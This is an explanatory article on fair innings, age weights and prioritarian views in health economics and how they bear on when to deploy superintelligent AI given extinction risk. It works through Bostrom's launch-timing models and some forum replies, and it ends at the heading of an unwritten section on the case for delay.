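# Fair innings and age-weighting arguments in the trade between faster AI and extinction risk

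## What fair innings and age weights are

The fair innings argument is the view that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, so people who have not had one have a stronger claim to more years than people who have. The name comes from cricket, where an innings is a turn at batting. Philosophers and health economists developed the argument in the 1980s and 1990s to decide which patient a hospital should treat when two will die without treatment and it has room for only one. Other writers approached the same problem with age weights, which are numbers that make a year of life, or a death, count for more or less depending on the person's age.

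Age also matters to the question of how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Without advanced AI, an 80-year-old in a rich country can expect to live roughly nine more years on average, and a 10-year-old roughly seventy. Suppose a company is ready to deploy a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work. If the deployment goes well, medicine may advance so quickly that both people live much longer and in better health. If it goes badly, both die. A few more years of safety work might lower the danger. The child has time to wait for that work, but the 80-year-old may well die before it is finished. The two therefore have reason to want different deployment dates, and the views on age that follow disagree about whose reason should count for more.

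Little published work applies fair innings or age-weighting arguments to the trade between faster AI and extinction risk. The most detailed treatment is a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He calls the deployment of superintelligent AI a launch and, for simplicity, treats it as one event that either succeeds or kills everyone. He grants that a real deployment would probably come in stages, but he expects the same trade-offs there. The extinction risk is the probability that a launch kills everyone alive.

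Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what people now living would lose, and the generations who would never be born do not count. Someone who does count them will usually accept much less risk, and the ages of people now alive will matter little to that decision.

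Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This is different from the observation that a hundred dollars usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. To show the difference, Bostrom imagines a rich man who is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so the money would do him as much good as it would do a poor man. A prioritarian would still give it to the poor man. When the benefit is years of life, prioritarians have to decide whether the worse-off person is the one with fewer years left or the one who has had fewer so far.

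Most of this literature uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as its unit. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that is judged equally good. To compare the two, researchers often ask people how long a life in full health would be as good as, say, fifty years with a given illness. Someone who answers forty values a year with the illness at 0.8 QALYs, so ten such years make eight QALYs.

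### Adding up the years

The simplest rule is to produce as many QALYs as possible and ignore who gets them. This already favours the young, because a cure usually gives a young patient more time. The economist Aki Tsuchiya's *QALYs and ageism* (2000) uses the established label "utilitarian ageism" for that tendency and compares six proposals that go further, preferring the younger patient even when both would gain the same number of years. If we simply add up the years in the opening case, the child would lose about seventy to extinction and the older person about nine.

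The rule counts only future years, though. If a treatment would give a 75-year-old eleven healthy years and a 30-year-old ten, the 75-year-old gets it, despite having already lived 45 years longer. Many tiny gains can also outweigh a few large ones. In *The Value of Life*, the British philosopher John Harris (1985) describes a choice between a drug that gives 121,000 people one extra month each and a drug that gives 1,000 people ten extra years each. The totals are 121,000 and 120,000 months, so a planner who adds up life-time must pick the first drug, but most people would pick the second. Harris takes this as a sign that total life-time is not what we care about, even when we say we would rather save the patient with longer to live.

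### A threshold at seventy

Harris named the fair innings argument and was the first to state it carefully, but he was never quite comfortable with it. He starts from the view that everyone who wants to go on living has the rest of their life to lose, however long that is, and that losing it wrongs an old person as much as a young one. Taken alone, this view implies that a hospital should draw lots between any two patients. Harris hesitates to accept that because someone who has already had a long and happy life could then keep a place on the ward while a young person died for lack of one.

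The argument settles that case with a threshold, which Harris sets at the traditional seventy years. People who die before seventy have missed a reasonable share of life. People who reach it have had what they were owed, and any further years are a bonus that may be cancelled when necessary to help someone else reach the threshold. If two patients are both under seventy, or both over it, the argument gives neither priority, and the hospital must again draw lots. The size of the benefit does not affect priority. Tsuchiya points out that the younger patient still comes before someone past the threshold even if the treatment would give her fewer years than it would give him.

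Harris holds that a 75-year-old's bonus years are as precious to him as anyone else's remaining time is to them. If he gives way to another patient, he does so because that patient would suffer an additional injustice that he has escaped. The view that years beyond about seventy add little value to the person living them is a separate one, which Bostrom calls the full cup.

The argument runs into a problem when a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis place. Both are under seventy, so it gives them equal chances. But the 30-year-old can reply that the argument is fair because people who have had less life should catch up, and that forty years looks like a good innings to her. If that reply works, it also works for a 20-year-old against a 30-year-old. The threshold then falls towards zero, and the rule becomes "always save the younger", which Harris finds invidious. He asks the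 reader to picture a fire in a lecture theatre, with rescuers shouting for the youngest students first.

Harris considers a way to stop the slide, which he credits to a colleague. Suppose most people need seven minutes to run a mile, and two runners who were promised a fair trial get only three and four minutes. Neither gets a fair trial, and the second runner's is no fairer than the first's, because nobody of average ability can run a mile in four minutes. Life may be similar. If it normally takes a certain time to get what life has to offer, falling short by thirty years may be no fairer than falling short by forty. Harris thinks this is half right. Completing the course matters, but people also care about how far they get, and someone who dies at 40 has lived longer than someone who dies at 30.

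So he falls back on a vaguer rule. The hospital may save the younger patient where no reasonable person would doubt that one patient is close to old age and the other is not. Where reasonable people would disagree, it should choose by lot. He calls the argument "a counsel of despair", to be used only when there is no way to save everybody who wants to live. The vagueness is deliberate, and it softens a problem that one of Tsuchiya's referees raised: a sharp line at seventy would let a patient die for being a few months past it, which seems as invidious as choosing between a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old.

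Another philosopher, Michael Lockwood, accepted the conclusion that Harris had tried to avoid. Lockwood's version has no threshold. He holds that it is inequitable for someone who has already lived longer to live longer still while a younger person dies, whatever their ages. Tsuchiya points out that if treatment would carry the younger patient well past the older one's present age, saving her leaves a wider gap between their lifespans than saving the older patient would. A rule meant to reduce such gaps then no longer gives a clear answer. Harris's threshold avoids this problem, since he can say that one more person reached seventy.

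Writers also disagree about what the unfairness consists in. Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* describes the argument as a complaint about institutions. It says that there is a lifespan we should each reasonably expect, and that it is unfair if people miss it purely because of how society is arranged. On that wording, a young man killed by lightning has been unlucky, while one who dies because of how his country allocates kidneys may have been wronged. Wagland writes about social arrangements in general, but if the wording is right, it would seem to cover deaths from a technology that somebody chose to deploy.

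### Williams's sliding weight

In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) replaced Harris's age threshold with a gradual scale. He agreed that people feel cheated if they die at 25 and that those who reach a great age are living on borrowed time. But he thought age at death was only a rough measure of a person's innings, since seventy years of illness are not the same as seventy years of health. He therefore measured an innings in QALYs over the whole of a life, both past and future. The aim is to reduce inequality in those lifetime totals and to quantify how much other health a society would give up to do so.

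In Tsuchiya's account, the fair innings is the expected lifetime total of QALYs that, if everyone had it, people would find exactly as good as the present unequal distribution. It is somewhat below the present average because people dislike inequality and would accept a lower average in exchange for equality. In an invented example, half a population can expect 57 QALYs and the other half 66, so the average is 61.5. A society with a moderate dislike of inequality might be equally content with 61.2 for everyone.

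Each person's gains then receive a weight. In the form that Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, reports, it is

weight = (F / H)^(1 + r)

where F is the fair innings, H is the person's own expected lifetime total, and r is a measure of how strongly society dislikes inequality. A person heading for less than the fair total gets a weight above one. Setting r to zero does not make the weights equal: the plain ratio F/H remains, and it still favours whoever has less.

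Williams estimated the fair innings of British men at 61 QALYs. Men in social classes 1 and 2, the skilled and professional classes, could expect a lifetime total of 65.8 QALYs at birth, 66.5 at age 40, 67.6 at 60 and 73.9 at 80. The total rises with age because survivors have already avoided an early death. With r left at zero, the weight falls from 0.93 at birth to 0.83 at 80. For men in the lower manual classes, 4 and 5, the expected total at birth was only 57, which gives a weight of 1.07. A newborn from the poorer group therefore has a stronger claim than a newborn from the richer one, even though they are the same age. The rule favours people whose lives are expected to be short or unhealthy, and age matters because people who die young have had short lives.

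The fair innings argument also applies to differences between the sexes. In most developed countries women live longer than men. *A "fair innings" between the sexes* (Tsuchiya and Williams, 2005) reports that, in many statistics, women in the worst-off class live at least as long on average as men in the best-off class. Women also spend more of their lives in poor health, but not enough to close the gap. If health gains count for more when they go to people with lower expected lifetime health, then men, as a group, have the stronger claim to them. Some readers will take that as a reason to help men, and others as a reason to doubt the method.

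The strength of the preference for the young depends on whether the weights are based on normal life expectancy at each age or on what will happen to the patient without treatment. Oliver calculated weights from normal life expectancy for men, and on those figures a QALY for a 20-year-old counts only about 12 per cent more than a QALY for an 80-year-old. Tsuchiya looks at what will happen without treatment, which makes the weights far steeper. On this reading, a young woman has a short innings in prospect if she will die next week without treatment, but not if she has a normal life expectancy. If she is 30, has been healthy and will die next week, her lifetime total without treatment is 30 QALYs, and her weight on Williams's figures is about two. Tsuchiya's reading seems better for life-saving care, since the purpose is to compensate people for a loss they are about to suffer.

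Williams concluded that fairness between generations calls for more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would require, but he still let an old patient come first if they would benefit much more than a younger one.

### Planning one life from the inside

The American philosopher Norman Daniels tried to remove the conflict between young and old. He argued that treating 70-year-olds worse than 50-year-olds is unlike treating one race worse than another, because today's 50-year-olds will be 70 in twenty years. If the rules stay the same, each person passes through both the favoured and the disfavoured ages, so everyone is treated alike over a lifetime.

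Daniels therefore asks how a prudent person would spread a fixed and fair share of health care over her own life, as Tsuchiya explains. She knows the medical facts and the budget, but not whether she will die at 30 or live to 95, and she wants the best chance of carrying out her plans, whatever they turn out to be. Most plans fit within a normal lifespan, but few could be completed in half that time. So when money is short, she spends it on reaching a normal old age and agrees in advance to forgo life-saving treatment after that. This does not sacrifice the old to the young, because she is dividing care between stages of her own life.

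The argument works only if the rule stays the same long enough for people to live their whole lives under it. A hospital that introduces age limits tomorrow does a disservice to people who are already 80, because they paid for other people's old age and will get nothing for their own. Daniels's reasoning also does not compare one person with another, so we can use it to rank two actual patients only if we assume the rule has been in force for generations.

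Daniel Callahan, an American bioethicist, reached a similar rule by asking what a society can afford and what makes a life good, with little appeal to fairness between patients. He thought that there would always be another disease to fight, at ever greater cost, and that a longer life was not the only way to a better one. He argued that society should try to bring everyone to a natural life span, which he put between the late seventies and the early eighties, and after that should relieve pain without prolonging life.

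### Young adults before infants

Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed the complete lives system, a set of rules for allocating scarce medical resources such as organs and vaccines, in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009). They argued that no single principle is enough and combined several. The system favors younger people over older ones, patients with a good prognosis over those with a poor one, and saving more lives over fewer. It uses a lottery to choose between people who are otherwise alike. In a public emergency, it can also give higher priority to people whose work saves others.

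Their "younger first" principle has an exception for the youngest. Priority is highest between about 15 and 40 and lower for both infants and the old. By adolescence, a person has received years of schooling and care and has formed plans that only a full life could complete. An infant has lived less, but has also received less care and has not yet formed such plans. The 10-year-old in the opening case would rank a little below a 20-year-old and well above the 80-year-old.

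A curve of similar shape once stood in the world's main statistics on disease. The DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, counts years that people lose to early death and to illness, and the Global Burden of Disease study uses it to compare countries and causes. In its early versions, which the physician and economist Christopher Murray designed, the weight of a year lived at age x was

C·x·exp(−βx), with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04.

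The factor x makes the weight rise from zero at birth, and the exponential later brings it back down. The slope of the curve is zero where 1 − βx = 0, so the weight peaks at x = 1/β, which is age 25. A year counts for about 1.52 at age 25, 1.11 at 10 and 0.54 at 80. The weight is above one from about age 9 to about 55.

The hump in Murray's weights reflects how people depend on one another, as Tsuchiya explains, and has nothing to do with fair shares. Adults in between support the very young and the very old, so an illness at 30 harms more people than the patient. Income and occupation also affect how much a person supports others, but the DALY ignored them on the grounds that everybody passes through every age, which isn't true of income levels.

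Critics objected that a year of health should count the same whoever has it, and some doubted that the curve matched public opinion. The 2010 round of the study, published in 2012, dropped both the age weights and the discount that had made future years count for less. By then, the study's leaders treated the DALY as a measure of how much health a population loses. The age weights had added a separate judgement about how much that loss matters to families and economies.

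### The prioritarian formula

Matthew Adler, Maddalena Ferranna, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich gave the fair innings idea a foundation in welfare economics in *Fair Innings? The Utilitarian and Prioritarian Value of Risk Reduction over a Whole Lifetime* (2021). Let U be the total well-being in one person's whole life, from birth to death. A utilitarian adds up U across people. A prioritarian adds up

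W = g(U₁) + g(U₂) + … + g(Uₙ)

where g rises as U rises but gets flatter. An extra year therefore adds less to W when it goes to a person whose life has already been long and good.

The value of a small cut in someone's risk of dying now is the size of the cut multiplied by the difference between g of her lifetime well-being if she survives and g of her lifetime well-being if she dies today. To simplify the opening example, suppose each year counts as one unit of well-being and g is the square root. For the 10-year-old child, who would otherwise live to 80, the difference is √80 − √10, or 5.78. For the 80-year-old, who would otherwise live to 89, it is √89 − √80, or 0.49. The square root therefore favours protecting the child by nearly 12 to 1, compared with nearly 8 to 1 when counting plain years.

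The paper's main result is that, between two people whose prospects are alike except for age, the prioritarian sum gives more weight to cutting the younger person's risk, even if the cut would add the same amount to each person's expected lifetime well-being. This is the fair innings judgement, reached without a threshold or a separate assumption about age. It also differs from the usual practice in economics, which values a cut in risk by what people would pay for it and so tends to value the safety of the rich more highly. In the paper's simulation with American incomes and death rates, a moderately curved g gave priority to the young and made income almost irrelevant.

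The results depend heavily on the shape of the curve g, and no experiment can show which shape is right. A nearly straight curve gives almost the same result as simple addition, while a very sharply bent one gives little weight to anything except the shortest lives. The formula has an advantage over a phrase like "a reasonable share of life" because it makes this choice explicit.

### One treatment, two patients

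Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment, which will give ten years in full health to either a 30-year-old or a 75-year-old. Both have been healthy until now, and whoever goes without it will die at once. The table applies each view to these two patients. The scores are calculated from the formulas above, with r set to zero for Williams and the square root used for the prioritarian sum. Scores can be compared only within a row.

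| View | The 30-year-old | The 75-year-old | Who comes first | Years the 75-year-old would need to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up QALYs | 10 | 10 | Neither | 10 |
| Harris's threshold of seventy | Below it | Past it | The 30-year-old | No number is enough |
| Daniels's planner, with a normal lifespan of 75 | Within it | At its end | The 30-year-old | No number is enough |
| Complete lives system | In the favoured ages | Well past them | The 30-year-old | No fixed number |
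| Whole-lifetime prioritarian sum | 0.85 | 0.56 | The 30-year-old | 15 |
| Williams's weights | 20.3 | 8.1 | The 30-year-old | 25 |
| DALY age weights | 14.3 | 5.4 | The 30-year-old | 37 |

Everyone except the simple adder chooses the 30-year-old, and for ordinary medicine the last column hardly matters, since no treatment gives a 75-year-old another 25 years of health. But the views differ a good deal in how many years the older patient would need to gain to reverse the choice. Williams's figure is sensitive to r, and at r = 1 the older patient would need more than sixty years. His estimate of the fair innings has no effect on the comparison, because the same 61 appears in both weights and cancels out.

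The threshold views also have problems with this case. Ten more years would take the younger patient only to 40, far short of seventy, so the treatment gives nobody a fair innings. If the comparison with the mile were wholly right, a death at 40 would be no fairer than a death at 30, and it would be hard to say how treating her had made the outcome fairer. Harris can answer that she would at least not lose out to someone who already has what she lacks. Callahan's natural span may end as late as the early eighties, in which case the 75-year-old has not reached it either and the age limit does not separate the two patients.

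### From the hospital to the launch

Harris offered his argument as a way to choose between people when not all of them can live. In rationing, one patient gets the machine and another dies for lack of it, so the years the second patient misses have, in a sense, gone to somebody else. A failed AI launch that causes extinction involves no such choice, because the 10-year-old and the 80-year-old die in the same event and nobody gets the years the child would have had.

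The conflict between ages arises earlier, when the launch date is chosen. An early launch exposes the child to a danger that more safety work might have reduced, while a later one makes the 80-year-old more likely to die of an ordinary illness shortly before a cure arrives. Whoever sets the date is therefore still choosing between lives, though only by shifting probabilities, and the possible gains are much larger than in a hospital. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that a successful launch would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Because people of every age could gain on that scale, the 15, 25 or 37 years in the table are no longer out of reach, and a weight that always favours the young in a hospital may not do so here.

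Williams, Daniels and the others were writing about health care, and applying their reasons to a launch goes beyond anything they claimed. Some of the reasons do not apply. Murray's weights put young adults first because other people rely on them, but extinction would leave no dependants to suffer the loss. Callahan wanted to stop medicine from consuming an unlimited share of a society's wealth, but refusing a launch for the sake of the young would not free medical resources for anyone. Daniels's planner accepts a poor deal in old age because she had a good one earlier under the same rule. A launch happens only once, so people who are 80 at the time would never have benefited from such a rule when they were young. The arguments from Williams and from Adler and his colleagues carry over more easily, because they depend only on how much life each person has had by the end, which in an extinction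 would be eighty years for an 80-year-old and ten for a 10-year-old.

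## The case for speed: the old have the least time to wait

People who want AI to advance quickly often begin by counting deaths. Bostrom's paper cites a figure of about 170,000 a day, which is roughly five million a month and 62 million a year. If a successful launch would cure most of what kills these people, each month of delay means millions die without the cure. Most of today's deaths come from age-related and other medical conditions, so waiting mainly harms the old and the sick.

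When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one reader argued that a pause in AI development would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, including the parents of everyone on the forum. The reader compared this to blocking a cancer cure until the patient has died, which harms the patient. Another reader replied that failing to help is different from harming, since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure. The first reader answered that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. That seems a fair description of a ban, but it works as an objection only if the operation doesn't endanger everyone else in the building. The first reader acknowledged that the case for acceleration depended in large part on the risk being low.

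A count of deaths also leaves out the benefits of delay. A year's delay that results in 62 million deaths may still be worthwhile if safety work in that year makes extinction much less likely. We need a model that includes both the deaths and the reduction in extinction risk to work out how long a delay is worthwhile.

### A dangerous operation

Bostrom compares fast AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any particular day is small, but she probably has only months left. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom thinks we are all in her position, because ageing will kill everyone now alive unless something changes.

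His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. Someone who faced a constant 0.07% a year would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the extinction risk, an immediate launch raises the average person's life expectancy when

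(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any x below about 97%. That is the average person's break-even risk, the highest extinction risk at which a launch still leaves them no worse off in expectation. It hardly varies with age. By the same arithmetic, it is 99.4% for an 80-year-old with nine years left and 95% for a 10-year-old with seventy. It varies much more with the size of the prize. If a launch gave the average person only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

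Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, in reply to several readers who took the figure as a recommendation. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up. It leaves out the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. Age starts to matter once that option is considered.

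### How long to wait

The second model lets the launch date vary. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40 for the average person, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the extinction risk if the launch happened today, and t the number of years until the launch. Safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If g is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The equivalent continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g), which is 0.105 in this example.

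At time t, the extinction risk is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's chance of still being alive is e^(−m₀t). Their expected remaining years are therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of reaching the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest where its slope is zero, and solving for that point gives the best delay:

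t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

A single year of waiting shows why the formula works. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting one year removes five percentage points of risk, and a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing a 50% chance of 1,400 years, an expected loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is well worth it. But each further year removes less risk than the one before, and people who die before the launch lose more as it becomes more likely to succeed. The gain and loss from waiting are equal when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or about 19%. Reaching that level takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and about eight months from 20%.

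Faster safety work can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. Delays are long when the risk is very high and progress is slow. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. Version 1.0 of the paper prints 14.3 for this case, an error that a reader found by recalculating Bostrom's table.

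Bostrom then changes three of the assumptions. He first discounts the future at 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. This reduces the weight of the 1,400-year prize much more than the weight of dying soon, so the best delay gets longer. In the formula, m₀ + r becomes m₀ + ρ + r, where ρ is the discount rate. With no safety progress, the best choice at a 50% risk is now never to launch, whereas before it was to launch immediately.

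Bostrom's next change assumes that life after a launch is twice as good as life now, which shortens the delay again because waiting postpones the improvement. The third makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although a person who valued every year equally would be indifferent. He represents this reluctance by valuing x discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to x^0.74, using an exponent from studies in health economics. The same exponent applied to unadjusted years would make a life of 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40, instead of 35 times.

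The table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| And extra years losing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The changes largely cancel out, so the last row is close to the first. The starting risk matters much more. Anyone who thinks it is 50% should want to wait most of a decade even on assumptions that favour haste, so the model supports speed only for people who think the risk is fairly low or that waiting will do little to reduce it.

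### The best delay by age

Bostrom's calculations are for the average person. He observes that the old and the sick should want an earlier date than the young and healthy, but he doesn't calculate how much earlier. We can calculate this by putting other values of remaining life expectancy into his formula. The next table uses the first set of assumptions, in which all years count equally and the risk falls by 10% a year.

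| Years left without advanced AI | Launch once the risk is down to | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 48% | None | 0.3 years |

The person with ten years left has about a 10% chance of dying in any given year. When the extinction risk is 50%, she therefore loses about 70 expected years by waiting a year, which almost exactly cancels the 70 she gains from the safer launch. The person with sixty years left loses only about 12 by waiting.

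The argument for haste is stronger when we compare how much each person loses if the launch comes at the wrong time for them. Suppose one person has sixty years left, another has ten, and the extinction risk starts at 20%. An immediate launch gives each of them 1,120 expected years. Waiting four years, the best delay for the younger person, raises her expectation by only about 22 years. It lowers the older person's by about 300 years, more than a quarter, because she has a one-in-three chance of dying before the launch. This seems to be the strongest form of the argument from age, and it doesn't require giving special weight to the old.

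The case for speed doesn't hold when the starting risk is high. At a starting risk of 50%, the delay that is best for the younger person, 12.7 years, adds 296 years to her life expectancy and takes 351 from the older person's. The gain and the loss are then nearly equal, so the decision depends on how many people there are of each age and whether we give any of them extra weight.

These figures also overstate how much the young risk by waiting, because the model gives each person the same death rate in every year before the launch. Someone with sixty years left has a 1.7% chance of dying in each of those years. Real death rates stay low for decades and then climb. On Bostrom's figures, healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of 0.05% to 0.08% a year, less than a twentieth of the model's rate for a person with sixty years left. Over four years, the model gives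 a 20-year-old a 6% chance of dying, when the true figure is about 0.3%.

With the realistic rate, she gains about 97 years from the four-year delay, not 22. She would also have no reason to stop at four years, because her death rate of 0.07% is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. Waiting therefore takes almost nothing from her lifespan until that rate begins to rise. If it has reached 0.2% a year by the time she is 40, when the extinction risk would have fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, she would still gain on these numbers by waiting a little longer. The gap between what is best for the young and for the old is therefore much wider than the table shows.

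The young have a reason to hurry if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, someone who faced only the 0.07% death rate would want to launch after about five years if the risk started at 20%, and after about fourteen years if it started at 50%. Bostrom similarly says that launching eventually could still be best even if people stopped dying altogether.

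Bostrom also worries that if the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, they may always have good personal reasons to wait. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reasons may have replaced them. The launch could then be delayed indefinitely while each generation died. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he is less confident if one company or international body decides.

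Many old people would accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom points out that young people also have parents and grandparents they don't want to lose. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out, so that family ties do little to soften the conflict between old and young.

### Fast development and a short pause

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to fall in a burst once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers will then be able to test that system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on.

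On that schedule, the pause people would want varies much less with age. With the same undiscounted formula and a starting risk of 20%, a person with ten years left would want a pause of about four months, and people with forty or sixty years left would both want about sixteen months. If the risk starts at 50%, people with ten and forty years left both want sixteen months, and the person with sixty wants about three and a half years. The oldest and youngest now differ by about two years, compared with more than twelve under steady progress, because when the danger falls that fast, even someone with little time left gains from waiting a few months.

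Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that the starting risk is 20% and that developers would by default need five years to build the system, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. Bostrom calculates that it would be best to skip those five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which means launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Old people would gain most from the time saved. But the calculation uses the same starting risk for a hurried project as for a careful one. If racing makes the system more dangerous, some or all of the benefit disappears.

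### More weight for people with shorter lives

The reasoning so far gives everyone's interests equal weight. Bostrom next brings in prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the interests of people who are worse off. He thinks this strengthens the case for speed, because people who are badly off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds.

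Bostrom counts people in poor countries among those who would gain from haste, because they can expect to die sooner than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so their people might have more years left on average and might therefore prefer a later launch. The gap in average remaining years among everyone now alive is much smaller than the gap at birth, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

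How the argument treats age depends on how we decide who is worse off. One measure is how many years a person has left, which makes the 80-year-old worse off than the child. Her interests already favour an early launch, so giving them extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. Suppose one person has sixty years left and another has ten, and the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If their years count equally, the delay that gives them the most expected years in total is about 4.2 years. If the older person's years count double, the best delay falls to about 2.4 years.

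This measure ignores how long people have already lived. It treats a 20-year-old with ten years to live as exactly as badly off as an 80-year-old with ten years to live, but most people would think the 20-year-old far less fortunate. Bostrom also discusses two alternatives that favour the young, a measure based on the years people have already had and the full cup view, but he rejects both.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people by the total length of their lives, counting the years they have lived and the years they can expect without superintelligence. It isn't obvious whether this makes the old or the young worse off. Old people have already survived the dangers that kill others early, but young people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom suggests that if life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising at recent rates, a graph of total lifespan against present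 age may be U-shaped, with its lowest point at around 80. Children would have long lives ahead of them, and people over 100 have already had long ones. Far more people are well below 80 than well above it, so on the whole the young would count as better off and their wish to wait would carry less weight. He leaves the question open for poor countries, where high infant mortality lowers the expected lifespan of newborns.

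Williams measured a fair innings in much the same way, except that he adjusted the years for health, but his measure gave the opposite result. For his professional-class men, the expected total rose steadily with age, so the young can expect shorter lives and should get more weight. The difference comes from the medical progress that Bostrom adds. In the opening case, the 10-year-old can expect to reach about 80 and the 80-year-old about 89. For the child to overtake her, progress over the next seventy years would have to add more than nine years to his life, or about one year and four months per decade. That could easily happen, but it is a forecast, and if it is wrong, the total-years measure supports delay.

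Relying on that forecast also creates some tension, because the more we expect ordinary medicine to achieve, the less the young need superintelligence to live long lives, and the longer they can wait for a safe one.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

One reader of Bostrom's LessWrong post complained that Bostrom models eight schedules of safety progress and three discount rates but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life substantially in the next few decades without superintelligence. His main tables therefore treat the chance as almost zero. The reader thought this omission turned a paper about everyone now alive into one written from the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family.

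Another reader defended the paper by pointing out that Bostrom does consider what would happen if death rates fell before a launch, and gives an example in which this completely changes the best policy. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch by fifty years. People would face five years at the present risk of death and forty-five at about a tenth of it, which is equivalent to waiting less than ten years at today's risk, and they would gain half a century of safety research.

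He also calculates what happens if death rates suddenly drop to 1/1,400 after a system is ready but before anyone deploys it. The calculations include a 3% discount rate, a better life after launch and the declining value of extra years. In the scenario with the early burst of safety progress, the drop leaves the best pause at 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20%, but lengthens it from 1.3 to 6.3 years at 50% and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80%. With a 1.5% discount rate, the pauses after the drop are 14.9 years at 50% risk and 33.8 years at 80%.

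The critic answered that these calculations show what a breakthrough would change but not how likely one is. That seems right. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough could considerably postpone the best launch date, so readers need an estimate of its probability before drawing conclusions from the main tables.

Bostrom, replying in the same discussion without giving numbers, agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, as would progress in cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. People would accept longevity treatments more readily, but progress has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach enough of the world to make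 much difference overall.

He added that AI systems short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he saw as another reason to make any pause as late as possible. He also pointed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that could kill many people during a long wait. If people could be made safe from both these disasters and ageing, he said, the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower pace.

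The objection matters most for the young. Suppose a breakthrough in ageing will come in thirty years with or without superintelligence. At the constant death rates used in the model, someone with a life expectancy of sixty more years has a 61% chance of living to see it, while someone with ten has a 5% chance. A real 20-year-old's chances are much better than 61%. This gives young people a strong reason to wait for a safer launch, but gives an 80-year-old almost none, because they are unlikely to live to see the breakthrough without an early launch.

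Counting total years of life may strengthen an old person's claim to faster AI. Bostrom points out that if people who survive until the breakthrough go on to live two hundred years or more, those who die shortly before it will have had much shorter lives than almost everyone younger than them. That would make them some of the worst-off people alive by this measure, and a prioritarian would give more weight to their interest in launching soon.

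## The case for delay: the young have not had their innings

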